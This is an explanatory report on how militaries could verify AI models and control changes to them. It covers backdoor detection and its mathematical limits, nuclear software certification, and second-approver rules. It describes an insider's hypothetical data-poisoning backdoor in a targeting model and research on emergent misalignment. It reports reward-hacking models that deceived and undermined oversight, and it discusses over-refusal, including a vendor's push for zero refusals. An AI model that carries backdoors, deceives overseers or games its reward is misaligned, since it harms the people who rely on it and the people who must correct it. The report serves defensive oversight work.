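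That is impressive for a method that needs neither the trigger nor the training data. But the researchers could score it only because they knew which word to look for, and a real auditor would have to pick the suspicious word out of the lists. The researchers also found that every method they tested failed on at least one backdoor or attempt at evasion.

Their control models are useful for anyone who would have to act on such lists. For each backdoor, they trained another model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Two apparent detections proved false because the harmless control produced the same results. So a method may reveal only that a model has seen something in training, not that it will misbehave.

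Subtle behaviours are even harder to detect. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tested two methods on a model that had begun to give harmful advice, and both found the problem. But both missed that another model had learned to assume its user was a woman. The assumption rarely showed in the 1,000 prompts used, and the methods instead reported that the model's answers had become shorter and less detailed, which was a real side effect of the training. A reviewer could similarly miss a model's response to a marking that appears on a few vehicles if none of the comparison prompts included that marking.

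With methods that look inside a model, it is also hard to tell where a difference came from. These methods look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that seem to stand for a concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this research, describes a partial solution in which the auditor runs the old model on the new data and the new model on the old data, and attributes to fine-tuning only the features that appear when the new model runs on the new data. The analysis tool can also produce false differences. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy model in which the researchers knew the true differences in advance, and an apparent gap between versions showed up under one configuration of the tool and vanished under another.

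According to *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), Anthropic used model diffing, which compares versions of a model, to track how Claude 4.5 Sonnet became aware of evaluations during training. A developer has every saved version of its own model, but a contractor who adapts a commercial model may never get the base weights, and without them it cannot make the comparison. A comparison might also miss a backdoor that was already in the base model, because both versions would have it.

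Even a comparison that picked out the painted marking would leave the reviewer needing an analyst who knows whose it is.

### Limits that better tools cannot remove

Some of these problems will shrink as tools improve, but there are also mathematical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studies classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories. It proves that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier so that someone who can only query it has no feasible way to find even one input on which the clean and corrupted versions differ. For some simple kinds of model, even an auditor who has the weights and the training data cannot feasibly detect the backdoor. The proofs rest on standard assumptions in cryptography, so a feasible way around them would also solve problems that cryptographers believe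 to be intractable.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, went further and constructed backdoors that leave almost no statistical trace in the weights, so that even an auditor with unlimited computing power could do little better than guess whether one is present. The result covers only deep networks that meet certain conditions, such as having a first layer of random numbers that training never changes. The language models that armed forces buy are not built this way. An earlier construction did cover a class of language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical.

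Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that, except in very small cases, no detector can work against every possible backdoor, so a detector has to assume something about what the attacker did. They add that detection can still succeed in particular situations, as it has in practice.

A real engineer's backdoor could still be detectable. Most attackers are not cryptographers, and someone who looked in the right place would easily find the 300 examples. But the proofs show that a clean scan cannot certify that a model is safe, however good the scanner becomes.

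Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest a remedy that does not depend on detection. In their constructions for simple models, the dishonest trainer uses the agreed data and procedure and tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from. Under a form of two-person control, several servers could generate those numbers together, so that the result is truly random as long as at least one server is honest. The trainer must also prove that they carried out the agreed computation, and producing that proof takes much more work than the training itself. Even then, the proof would not help if the trainer had also chosen the data.

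### What a reviewer can truthfully sign

For each stage of the pipeline, the table lists the facts a second person can check and what that person would still not know after an honest and competent check.

| Stage | What the reviewer can sign | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Web data | "This is the approved filter, and it caught the bad samples we planted." | Which poisoned documents it missed |
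| Fine-tuning data | "I read these examples, I know who or what produced each one, and I agree with the answers." | Effects that are not visible in the examples |
| Code and settings | "I read the changes, and the run used this code, this data and these random numbers." | Faults that the reviewer overlooked, and what the model learned |
| Approvals | "These named people approved this run before it began." | Whether they understood what they approved |
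| Testing | "The model gave these answers to these questions." | Its answers to questions that nobody asked |
| Comparison with the base model | "This method, with these settings, found these differences." | Differences that it missed, and whether the ones it found are harmful |
| Deployment | "The installed file has the same fingerprint as the file we tested." | Anything the model learned before the test |

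A training run is hard to verify while it is in progress. The fingerprint that protects a finished model is of little use then, because the weights keep changing and, as Banerjee and Aarne note, there is no stable version to check against. They suggest signing saved copies during the run, recording the data, settings and test results for each, and testing every saved copy as well as the final model. An inspector might also be able to replay part of the run from these records.

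No row of the table covers the model's disposition. An officer cannot know whether a model will obey lawful orders and refuse unlawful ones, and people who have to certify that it will would probably learn to sign without thinking. It would be better to ask for the narrower statements. For the 300 examples, an analyst could have signed that they had read the whole batch, that the marking belonged to a medical service, and that they had confirmed this with somebody other than the engineer. If the marking had been intended for missile launchers, an honest analyst could not have signed.

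## How is nuclear weapon software certified, and does that suit models?

In the US Air Force, an organisation separate from the developer examines the most dangerous parts of the software in nuclear weapon systems, and a safety office decides whether crews may use the software. This is probably the closest precedent for certifying a military AI model, because model weights, like software, are stored in files that one insider could alter.

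### What the certifiers have to establish

The Department of Defense judges every nuclear weapon system against four surety standards, which appear in the Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014). The armed services must have measures that:

- stop a weapon from producing a nuclear yield if it is in an accident or a crew jettisons it
- prevent anyone from deliberately arming, launching or releasing a weapon without proper orders
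- prevent accidental arming, launch or release, both in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones such as a fire
- keep the weapons adequately secure.

According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, the chance of a premature detonation must not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in a credible accident. Trials alone could hardly establish such odds, because showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a failure.

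Engineers rely on physical design instead. A modern warhead has two switches called stronglinks between its power source and its detonators. One of them lets power through only when it receives a particular pattern of electrical pulses, and a person has to enter that pattern because the weapon does not store it.

A trained model contains nothing like a stronglink. Its refusal to fire is a learned tendency, and nobody can calculate how likely that tendency is to fail. More trials would not help against a planted backdoor, because a backdoor is not a random fault.

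### Finding the critical parts

Under the Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020, amended 2022), the office that manages a weapon system begins by tracing its critical signals, which are actions or messages that help to ready a nuclear weapon for use or to make it safe again. The office follows each signal from the person who gives the order to the part that carries it out, listing every component on the way and what each could do to the signal.

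A component is critical if it can interpret a critical signal, or alter one in a way that could wrongly ready the weapon or keep it from returning to a safe state. A component that only passes on an encrypted signal is not critical. The Air Force counts scripts, configuration files and data files as software, so a model's weights and system prompt would probably count too if they could affect a critical signal.

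A component's role determines which of three checks it receives.

| Check | Software it covers | Who carries it out | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-check analysis | Components that start, alter or validate a critical signal, or share memory with one that does | An independent organisation | Faults, unintended functions and sabotage |
| Safety analysis and technical evaluation | Components that pass on targeting data, supply navigation information or test the weapon system | An independent organisation | Faults, on the assumption that nobody caused them deliberately |
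| Regression testing | Updated software that connects to critical software but should not affect it | The developer, or a body that the programme office names | Signs that the update disturbed a critical signal |

### The cross-check

In a nuclear safety cross-check analysis, the analysts allow for possible tampering with the software. The Department of the Air Force requires them to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. They cannot work for the same company as the developer. If both groups belong to the government, they may not share a superior below the commander of a major command or the head of an agency. The developer may not hire former analysts to work on the same programme for at least three years.

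The analysts write their own tests for sabotage and keep them from the developer. They obtain compilers and other tools from the original suppliers so that the developer cannot substitute a tampered one. They read the source code and run the final tests on equipment equivalent to the real equipment. They also rebuild the program from its source and compare the result bit by bit with the developer's version. Their fault reports must not reveal which test found the fault, and they send any report of apparent sabotage directly to the Air Force Safety Center, which certifies the software.

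The Air Force also restricts how developers write the software, which makes it easier to analyse. Developers must trace each safety requirement through the specification and design to the code and a test. They must also write new programs in Ada, C or C++ and remove unused code. A program may not modify its own instructions, and auditors must be able to understand even code that a tool generated.

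### Approval, and what happens after a change

To certify a nuclear weapon system, the Department of Defense requires an independent analysis of the whole system and its operating procedures, as well as certified software. Where they apply, the evidence also includes analyses of inadvertent (accidental) launch and unauthorised launch. The unauthorised launch analysis works through the human actions that could defeat a weapon's safeguards and estimates how likely it is that people could launch the weapon without authority.

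These analyses go to a study group drawn from the armed services, Strategic Command and other bodies. No member may be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the system. The group watches crews at work, drafts safety rules and signs a report that must include dissenting opinions. After that, nobody may change the report except to correct administrative errors. An under secretary of defense must approve the safety rules before the system qualifies for use.

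The Air Force may then field only the certified version of the software. It enforces this through the Department of the Air Force's instruction *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020, amended March 2026).

To change a certified system, its manager files an impact statement. The offices responsible for certification, rather than the manager, decide whether the change affects the certification, according to the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF) Appendix B*. The Department of Defense requires recertification after any modification that could degrade nuclear surety. Moving critical software to a different processor, or rebuilding it with different tools, requires a new independent analysis even if the source code is unchanged. The Safety Center can also order one when many small changes to neighbouring software accumulate.

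According to the U.S. Air Force's *MIL-STD-1822A(USAF)*, the service certifies people and units separately from equipment and software. It can also withdraw a certificate, and Air & Space Forces Magazine reported one such case, which involved a unit rather than software. On 27 January, General Donald Hoffman, then head of Air Force Materiel Command, decertified the 898th Munitions Squadron in New Mexico. The order suspended the squadron's usual maintenance of nuclear weapons, and Hoffman said this would give it time to make necessary changes. The head of the nuclear weapons centre that oversaw the squadron had requested the order, so the chain of command acted against one of its own units. To withdraw a model as quickly, a force would need an earlier approved version or a way to do the work without a model.

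### What could carry over

The analysis of unauthorised launch may be the easiest part to adapt, because analysts begin with people and their access. At the defence contractor whose engineer added 300 examples about a painted marking, they would list what each employee could change alone. They would find that an engineer could add training examples that nobody else read, and they could report that weakness without finding a bad example.

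Independent analysis could also be applied to AI models, including the rule that developers do not see the tests. The three-year hiring ban would be harder to copy because few people can test advanced models, and a contractor might struggle to recruit if it could not hire former testers for so long. The ban protects knowledge of the test methods, which go out of date faster for AI models than for missile software, so a shorter ban might be enough.

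The impact statement would suit models well. The engineer in the example could have called the 300 additions a routine correction, but under the Air Force's procedure someone else would have decided whether they were.

Rebuilding a model would be only a partial check. Analysts could fine-tune the same base model on the same data, but training processors often produce slightly different weights on each run, so an exact match might be impossible without special precautions. Even an exact match would not reveal a corrupt example in the approved data.

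Sorting components by function works for the system around a model but not for the model itself. Programmers can keep critical code in a separate part of memory, where a fault elsewhere cannot reach it. But a language model uses the same weights to summarise reports and to rank vehicles, so training it to do one task better can change how it does the other. Under the Air Force's rule about shared memory, the whole model would be critical.

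### Requirements with no code behind them

Reviewers cannot trace a model's requirements to code as they can for nuclear weapon software. The Air Force, for example, requires that a program send a critical signal only after checking that all the conditions for it hold. A reviewer can find the routine that sends the signal, read the check and confirm that nothing bypasses it. A model required never to rank a marked ambulance as a target has no routine that a reviewer could check in this way.

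A contractor could trace that requirement to training examples and test scenarios instead. This would be weaker, because it would prove only that the contractor had tried to teach and test the behaviour. It would still be worth doing, since in the case of the painted marking it would have exposed the gap in the test scenarios.

The rule against unused code does not work for models, for a related reason. The Air Force prefers to check compliance by running tests until every statement in the program has executed at least once. A malicious routine that waits for a secret input would stand out, because no ordinary test would run it. In many models, nearly every weight takes part in every answer, so tests could use all of them without triggering a backdoor.

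Some models would also break other rules. A model that kept learning in the field would, in effect, be changing its own instructions. The Air Force also bars algorithms that behave randomly from software that must cancel a critical signal, and language models usually pick their words partly at random. Developers can freeze the weights and switch off the randomness, so these two rules are easier to satisfy than the requirement for readable code.

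### Slow certificates and fast models

Certification time varies by system, but some waiting periods are fixed. For a new or modified weapon system, the study group must receive its papers at least 30 days before it starts work, and the safety rules must be in place 60 days before the system enters service. These periods add up to 90 days, not counting the time needed for the study, the report and the approval of the rules. The cross-check analysis runs throughout development.

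Companies often replace their leading models within months, so a model that went through the whole process could be out of date by the time a unit received it. An older model could still do a narrow job well, such as recognising a launcher, but its age would matter more if it had a known weakness that its successor had fixed.

Commercial software that controls facilities such as weapon stores can be exempt from the Air Force's full criteria if, among other conditions, it has been on the market for at least five years. That is a long time for language models, since one that old would predate ChatGPT.

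The Air Force forbids continuous delivery for nuclear critical software. Developers using this method release frequent small updates once automated tests have passed, and for nuclear software this would bypass the independent analysts. The nuclear side of the service is also under some pressure to move faster. In June 2025 the Air Force Safety Center announced a rewrite of the software manual, with publication expected that year (Segura, *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria*, 2025). More than 80 specialists took part, and Colonel Andrew Lazar, who led the division, told them its staff would help get systems to the warfighter "without slowing you down". The 2020 edition, as amended, still appears to be in force.

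### Reserving the full process for a few functions

The Air Force already has a way to combine slow certification with fast updates. It allows continuous delivery of less important software in a nuclear weapon system if the critical software takes no data or commands from that software. The critical software may still send out status information.

A force could arrange an AI system in the same way. A small conventional program would check that an order was genuine, release the weapon and obey a command to stop. Independent analysts would certify that program line by line. The model would be separate from it and could be changed more often, under lighter controls that depended on the risk of each change. The nuclear rules require two separate human actions before software sends the final signal to launch or release, but one person may perform both, so a force that wanted two people would have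 to add that requirement.

This division would cover the functions in which a single fault could be catastrophic, and it would use scarce analysts where their method works, but it would leave out much of what military models do. The Air Force does not require nuclear safety certification for aircraft mission-planning software, because the operator who enters the target into the weapon system supplies the human decision. By the same reasoning, a model that ranks targets for an officer would need no certificate. Yet the engineer's 300 examples could push a launcher to the bottom of a long list, and the officer might see its rank without knowing the reason for it. Such models need an independent check of their training data and tests, even if they never go through full certification.

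The division also fails when the model has to make the critical decision itself. If an autonomous drone has lost contact with its operator and must choose a target, its model is part of the firing sequence. No analyst could honestly certify that model to the standard for nuclear software. When a programme cannot meet an Air Force requirement, it can request a formal deviation. A force that wanted such a drone could use a similar procedure, requiring a named official to accept in writing that nobody had been able to verify how the model chooses its targets.

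## Which changes should need a second approver?

Only a few functions of a military AI system would get the full certification that nuclear software gets. For the rest, a force could use a lighter rule that requires a second person to approve each proposed change to a model before it takes effect. But engineers change models often, and few people are competent to check their work.

### The cost of reviewing everything

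Suppose a contractor makes 200 changes a week to the data, training code, prompts and settings of its military models, and a careful review takes four hours. Reviewing every change would take 800 hours a week, or 20 people working full time. If only one in ten needed a second approver, the reviews would take 80 hours, or two people working full time.

These figures are assumptions. Four hours is too long for a one-line edit and too short for a batch of 300 training examples. But even at two hours a review, the contractor would need ten full-time reviewers who could otherwise be building models. A contractor is more likely to hire two reviewers and send them all 200 changes. They would have 24 minutes for each change and would probably start approving changes they had not read.

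Sorting the 200 changes by hand would also take 50 hours a week, at 15 minutes each, so software has to do most of it. The 180 changes that no second person reads are the obvious place to hide a harmful one. A reviewer could check nine of them at random every week, which would take another 36 hours, but a single harmful change would still have a 95 per cent chance of not being selected.

The rule for deciding which changes need a second approver matters as much as the review itself. It should pick out changes that could alter whom a model obeys, what it refuses or what it treats as a target. The contractor could sort changes by their purpose, by the part of the pipeline they touch, or by how much they change the model's measured behaviour.

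### Why purpose is a poor guide

Sorting changes by purpose takes little effort because engineers already know why they are making each one. A change meant to alter the model's refusals would need a second approver, but one meant to improve its coding would not. A dishonest engineer, such as the one who added the 300 examples about a painted marking, could get around this rule by lying. The rule can also fail when the engineer is honest, because training a model for one purpose can change unrelated behaviour.

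The best-known evidence is an effect called emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that these included telling users to electrocute themselves and advocating eradicating humanity.

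Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* and found that training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused it. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for ways to make quick money with a list that began with robbing a bank. Training on correct advice had no such effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, and it is harder for reviewers to spot.

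The framing of the examples matters too. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that Betley and colleagues saw no effect from secure code, or from insecure code that the training data presented as educational. A reviewer who looked only at the code could not have told the harmful insecure set from the educational one.

The effect varies widely between models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports that in the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, insecure code causes the effect only in the versions specialised for programming. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured how far each model moved from its original behaviour (0) towards the worst possible (1). The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Part of Ministral's shift may reflect lost ability, because it did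 worse on ordinary tests, and the fine-tuning method may have had little influence on Qwen3.8 because of its unusual design. The researchers also trained each combination of model and data only once.

Even harmless training data may make a model less safe. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning on as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safety training. Content filters cannot catch these examples because nothing in them is harmful. In contrast, the models that Domingues and colleagues trained on good answers to the same prompts hardly changed. The damage probably depends on the model and the examples, so an engineer who marks a change as having no effect on safety is guessing.

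The size of a change is also an unreliable guide to whether it needs a second approver. Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 200 harmless samples suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. Repairs are not always this effective. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) gives an example in which harmless training only reduced the misalignment score of a model's answer from 95 to 55. But if 200 samples can improve a model's disposition, a contractor should not exempt small batches from review.

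### Sorting by place in the pipeline

If the contractor keeps each kind of material in its own files, software can easily sort changes by the part of the pipeline they touch, without relying on the engineer's description. Banerjee and Aarne want several people to authorise filter updates, changes to datasets and the deployment of models. Changes to system prompts should also need this approval, as an incident at xAI shows.

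At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, somebody changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about business software. In a statement reprinted by the technology news site VentureBeat, xAI said the edit was unauthorised and had circumvented its review process for prompt changes. The company promised to publish its prompts, stop employees from editing them without review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. According to The Decoder (2025), xAI had also blamed an unauthorised edit for an incident that February.

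xAI did not name the person responsible or explain how they got past the review, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a junior engineer or an executive. In July 2025, members of a congressional task force asked xAI which of the promised checks it had put in place, in a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office (*Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*).

A prompt edit takes effect without a training run, so reviewers don't have days to catch a mistake, as they do with a batch of data. People noticed the Grok edit quickly because the answers were public and bizarre. Few people would see a slight change in how a targeting model ranks vehicles, and a force could hardly publish a classified prompt. But prompts are short, and a second person can read an edited paragraph in minutes, so requiring a second approver for prompt edits is one of the easiest controls to apply.

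The drawback of sorting by pipeline stage is that the categories are broad. If half of the 200 weekly changes added or corrected training data, and all of those needed a second approver, the contractor would again need ten reviewers.

### Sorting by measured behaviour

A contractor could also run the same tests before and after each change, and require a second approver only when the model's answers differed. This would catch unintended side effects, as long as the tests covered them.

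A short test can clearly miss a real change in a model's behaviour. Researchers usually measure emergent misalignment with eight standard questions. When Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned their eight models on insecure code, the models scored an average of 0.00 on those questions, meaning that virtually none of their answers were misaligned. Yet on a separate set of questions about discrimination, the models had moved 0.18 of the way from their starting rate to the worst possible rate. The researchers also compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the standard questions. In 68 per cent of the pairs, the two models differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour in the fuller tests. AI judges scored the answers, and they make mistakes.

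Quality tests help even less. *SPQR* (2025) reports that harmless fine-tuning often weakened safety while output quality held steady or improved. A dishonest engineer could also split one harmful change into ten, each too small to trigger a review. The contractor would therefore have to add up small changes, as the Air Force can for nuclear software.

Wang and colleagues looked inside the model instead. They identified an internal feature they associated with toxic characters and found that it distinguished misaligned models from normal ones. Sometimes it signaled a problem before the model's answers showed one. The method requires access to the weights and might miss a change in disposition that does not involve this feature.

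Tests like these can justify requiring a second approver for a change, but not waiving the requirement. The most workable rule would require a second approver for changes to certain files and for any other change with a large measured effect. Engineers would record the purpose of each change, but that would not affect whether it needed a second approver.

### A list for a military model

Unlike nuclear software, a language model has no separate critical components, so the contractor has to sort the changes instead. The table lists two proposed tiers of changes that would need a second approver.

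| Tier | What changes | Example | Who might want to avoid review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obedience and refusal | Examples or prompt text about whose orders the model follows | A leader who wants fewer refusals |
| 1 | Target classes | Adding, removing or re-ranking a type of vehicle, or linking its rank to a marking | An engineer working for an enemy, or an officer under pressure to find targets |
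| 1 | Reward definitions | The scoring rule that decides which answers training reinforces | An engineer who wants better test results |
| 1 | The sorting rule | Moving any item off this list | Anyone in the rows above and below |
| 2 | Safety filters | Letting through data that the filter used to discard | A team whose data the filter keeps rejecting |
| 2 | Evaluation sets | Dropping a test scenario or lowering the pass mark | A manager with a delivery date |

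In tier 1, the second approver would read the entire change, and the contractor would repeat all its tests before release. In tier 2, the approver would read the change, but the contractor could agree in advance to allow some routine updates. Everything else, such as examples of well-written reports, would need only automatic tests and random checks.

Reward definitions are in tier 1 because changing a few lines can affect everything the model learns. In reinforcement learning, a program scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a scoring program that rewarded wrong answers, the model became more misaligned as training went on. In a separate experiment, models that learned to cheat the scoring on real coding tasks deceived and undermined oversight more often, though they did not become broadly malicious.

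The list is incomplete because emergent misalignment can start with data that belongs in neither tier. The contractor could reduce the risk by combining each week's ordinary data into one training run and comparing the model's behaviour before and after. If the comparison showed anything unusual, the whole batch would move into tier 2.

Nearly all the training data for a model that only ranks targets would fall into tier 1, so the two reviewers in the earlier calculation would be enough only if such models made up a small part of the contractor's work.

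### Who could abuse the sorting

Whoever classifies the changes can decide which ones escape review. An engineer could avoid review by saving target data in a folder meant for report-writing examples. Software that checked the content of a change as well as its location would make this harder, and it should assign any change it cannot classify to tier 1.

People in senior positions could do more damage because they could change the rule that decides which changes need a second approver. An executive or official could declare a whole category of changes routine without touching any training data. Changing that rule should therefore require at least as many approvers as the most sensitive change it governs, and none of them should be people whose work would then escape review.

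People with no bad intentions can also push to exempt more changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a scheme that lets medical device makers update their products without a new review each time. An official recalled in an FDA webinar that when the agency asked for comments on the scheme, some commenters wanted it to cover more kinds of change.

### Approving some changes in advance

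A military contractor could save reviewers' time by using a scheme like the FDA's for medical devices that use AI. A company applying to sell such a device can also submit a plan for future updates. The current guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The company may then make those changes without a new application. A law of December 2022 provides for this, according to Innolitics' *2024 FDA Guidance* (2024), a transcript of the previous edition. That edition also included an instruction to set the pass marks for each update in advance.

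For example, the makers of Fibresolve, a system that helps doctors diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained its model under a plan that the FDA had already authorised. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same accuracy targets as the original on test data from patients who were not in the training data. The makers also had to show that it was no worse than the old version for particular groups of patients.

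Most devices still lack such a plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of 168 machine-learning devices the agency authorised in 2024 had one.

Two approvers at a military contractor could sign a plan that lets engineers add new photographs of a launcher the model already recognises, as long as the photographs come from a named source and the model still passes an agreed test. Changing the launcher's rank or adding a new target class would still need a full review. If 12 of the 20 controlled changes each week fitted such a plan, reviews would take 32 hours a week instead of 80.

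Such plans suit changes to a model's accuracy better than changes to its disposition. Doctors can often confirm later whether a diagnosis was right, but no comparable figure shows whether a model will refuse an unlawful order. A plan that allowed new examples of known vehicles could have permitted the 300 examples about the painted marking, and the model would still have passed its tests because no scenario included the marking. Changes to obedience and refusal should therefore never qualify for advance approval, and changes to target classes should qualify only when they do not alter any rank.

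### What the controls would cost

Review takes time, and delay can cause harm. A surgeons' society warns in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* that without well-designed plans, regulatory bottlenecks could keep improvements from reaching patients. On a battlefield, an enemy might repaint its launchers overnight, and a model whose update was still awaiting approval would miss them. Banerjee and Aarne, who favour these controls, acknowledge that many of them impose "significant productivity taxes" that discourage companies from adopting them. The Department of Defense also wants new models in service quickly, which gives its contractors another reason to limit the changes that need a second approver.

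The controls could also lead users to abandon a model. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) of EdgeRunner AI, which develops military models, argue that a model must not refuse a soldier's legitimate question. They tested 34 models on 221 realistic questions written by US Army veterans, on subjects such as terrorist tactics. One model refused 98.2 per cent of the questions. EdgeRunner's own 20B model refused 96.7 per cent, but after a single alteration it refused 29.0 per cent, and its scores on other military tasks fell by an average of 2 per cent. FitzGerald and colleagues want to reduce refusals to zero with more specialised training.

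The veterans deliberately chose questions that a model was likely to refuse, so these figures do not show how often models refuse soldiers in practice. The company also has a commercial interest in the argument. Still, soldiers will stop using a model that won't discuss explosives, and a contractor should be able to fix that without months of paperwork.

A second approver need not slow this down much, because the fix was a single change. Even a 40-hour review would take only half of the two reviewers' time for one week. Scores on other military tasks hardly moved, so an approver could have learned little from them about how much the model's disposition had changed. The approver would need to give the altered model plainly unlawful orders and check that it still refused them, because legitimate questions cannot test this.

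## How can duties be split between contractors and government?

If a contractor employs both people who approve a change to a military model, an executive can pressure both to approve it. Giving one of the approvals to the government would make that harder. But the government and its suppliers know different things about a model, and in 2026 the Department of Defense had a dispute with one supplier, Anthropic, over how much say a company should have.

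### Who supplies the models

Private companies train the general-purpose models that the US armed forces use. In December 2025 the Department of Defense announced GenAI.mil, a chat platform for unclassified work, with Google's Gemini as its first model. On 31 August 2026 it added Starshield AI's Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a military version of OpenAI's chatbot, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. The department intends the platform for more than 3 million service members, civilian staff and contractors, and has cleared all three products for sensitive unclassified data.

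TechSpot reported agreements with eight companies for classified networks: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX and Reflection AI. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also provide the cloud computers on which the models run. Nvidia and Reflection AI were included to supply open models, which a customer can inspect and modify, although Reflection AI had not yet released one.

A military version can differ from the public product in its weights, its safeguards, its hosting or only its terms of use, and a buyer cannot tell which from the name. For example, Claude Gov, a set of models Anthropic has supplied to national security users since March 2025, has fewer restrictions than the commercial Claude. Anthropic was one of the few suppliers on classified networks until early 2026 and is now on neither list.

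### What each side can see

The best public account of such an arrangement comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the department. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Claude Gov was supplied, relying largely on evidence from Anthropic that the government did not rebut.

Anthropic trains each model and delivers it to the department or to a prime contractor. The department and the cloud providers then test its security, give it realistic prompts, and compare its answers with baselines and human answers. Anthropic does not run or supervise these tests. Once the model is in service, Anthropic cannot see the prompts it receives, change its weights or shut it down. To update the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.

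Undersecretary Michael complained in March that a supplier could stop a model in the middle of an operation, but Anthropic apparently could not do this. The government later dropped its claim that the company could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A refusal trained into the weights before deployment could still interrupt a task.

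The Pentagon knows how it uses AI models but has much less insight into how they are trained. Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) quotes government lawyers calling the models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque".

Agencies can also use the wrong version of a model. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the CDC and other companies to solve the problem, and the California court found no sign that the CDC thought the refusals were malicious.

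### Four ways to divide the work

The table compares four ways of dividing the work. It assumes that each organisation's staff follow the rules except for one dishonest insider.

| Arrangement | Company's part | Government's part | Who could still change the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on delivery | Chooses data, trains, fine-tunes | Tests the finished model and installs it | A company insider whose change passes the tests |
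| Government data and release keys | Trains the base model and runs the fine-tuning | Chooses the fine-tuning data, tests, approves the release | A company insider working on the base model, or an official who prepares data that nobody else reads |
| Second contractor as verifier | One company trains, another reads its data and writes hidden tests | Hires both and settles disagreements | An insider at the first company whose change the verifier misses |
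| Open model, tuned in-house | Publishes the weights | Does everything else | A government engineer, unless another office checks the work |

Claude Gov came closest to testing on delivery, which would not have caught the engineer's 300 examples about a painted marking.

If the government controlled the fine-tuning data, the engineer would find it much harder to tamper with the model. An office in the department would fix the set of 20,000 examples and record its fingerprint. The company would train only on files that matched, and would sign a record of the code and settings. Officials would compare that record with what they had approved, test the model and release the weights. The engineer could no longer add examples unnoticed, but an officer in the data office could, so the company would need the right to read the set and to stop a run if something looked wrong. That right would be limited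 if the department trained models on classified data that company staff rarely saw.

This arrangement also needs officials who understand training data. If the department has to ask the company's engineers what each batch is for, it will in practice be approving their explanations rather than the data.

A second contractor could supply the missing skill, but the companies that know most about large models compete with each other, and none will want to share its base weights with a rival. A specialist testing firm could read the fine-tuning data and write scenarios that the first company never sees, since neither task requires the weights.

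Tuning an open model in-house would give the department the most control, and there would be no supplier to object. It would also put all the insiders under one chain of command. Any backdoor planted by the original developer would still be in the weights.

For a targeting model, the most practical choice is probably for the government to control the fine-tuning data and a separate contractor to write the hidden tests. No arrangement in the table includes a government approver in the training of a commercial base model. The department could ask for evidence that the company has its own joint approvals for that training, but as one of many customers it may have little leverage.

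### What purchasing rules require

The Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for US government purchasing, has long barred agencies from contracting out inherently governmental functions. These are tasks so closely tied to the public interest that government employees must do them, such as commanding military forces and deciding an agency's policy. Contractors may evaluate another contractor's performance, though the regulation lists this among tasks that are close to being inherently governmental. So a testing firm may check a model, but a government official should decide whether to accept it.

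It is harder to say whether contractors or officials should choose training examples. An engineer whose examples determine where an ambulance ranks in a list of targets is arguably making military policy. The regulation was not written with this in mind, but its reasoning supports having officials decide the rankings and contractors apply them.

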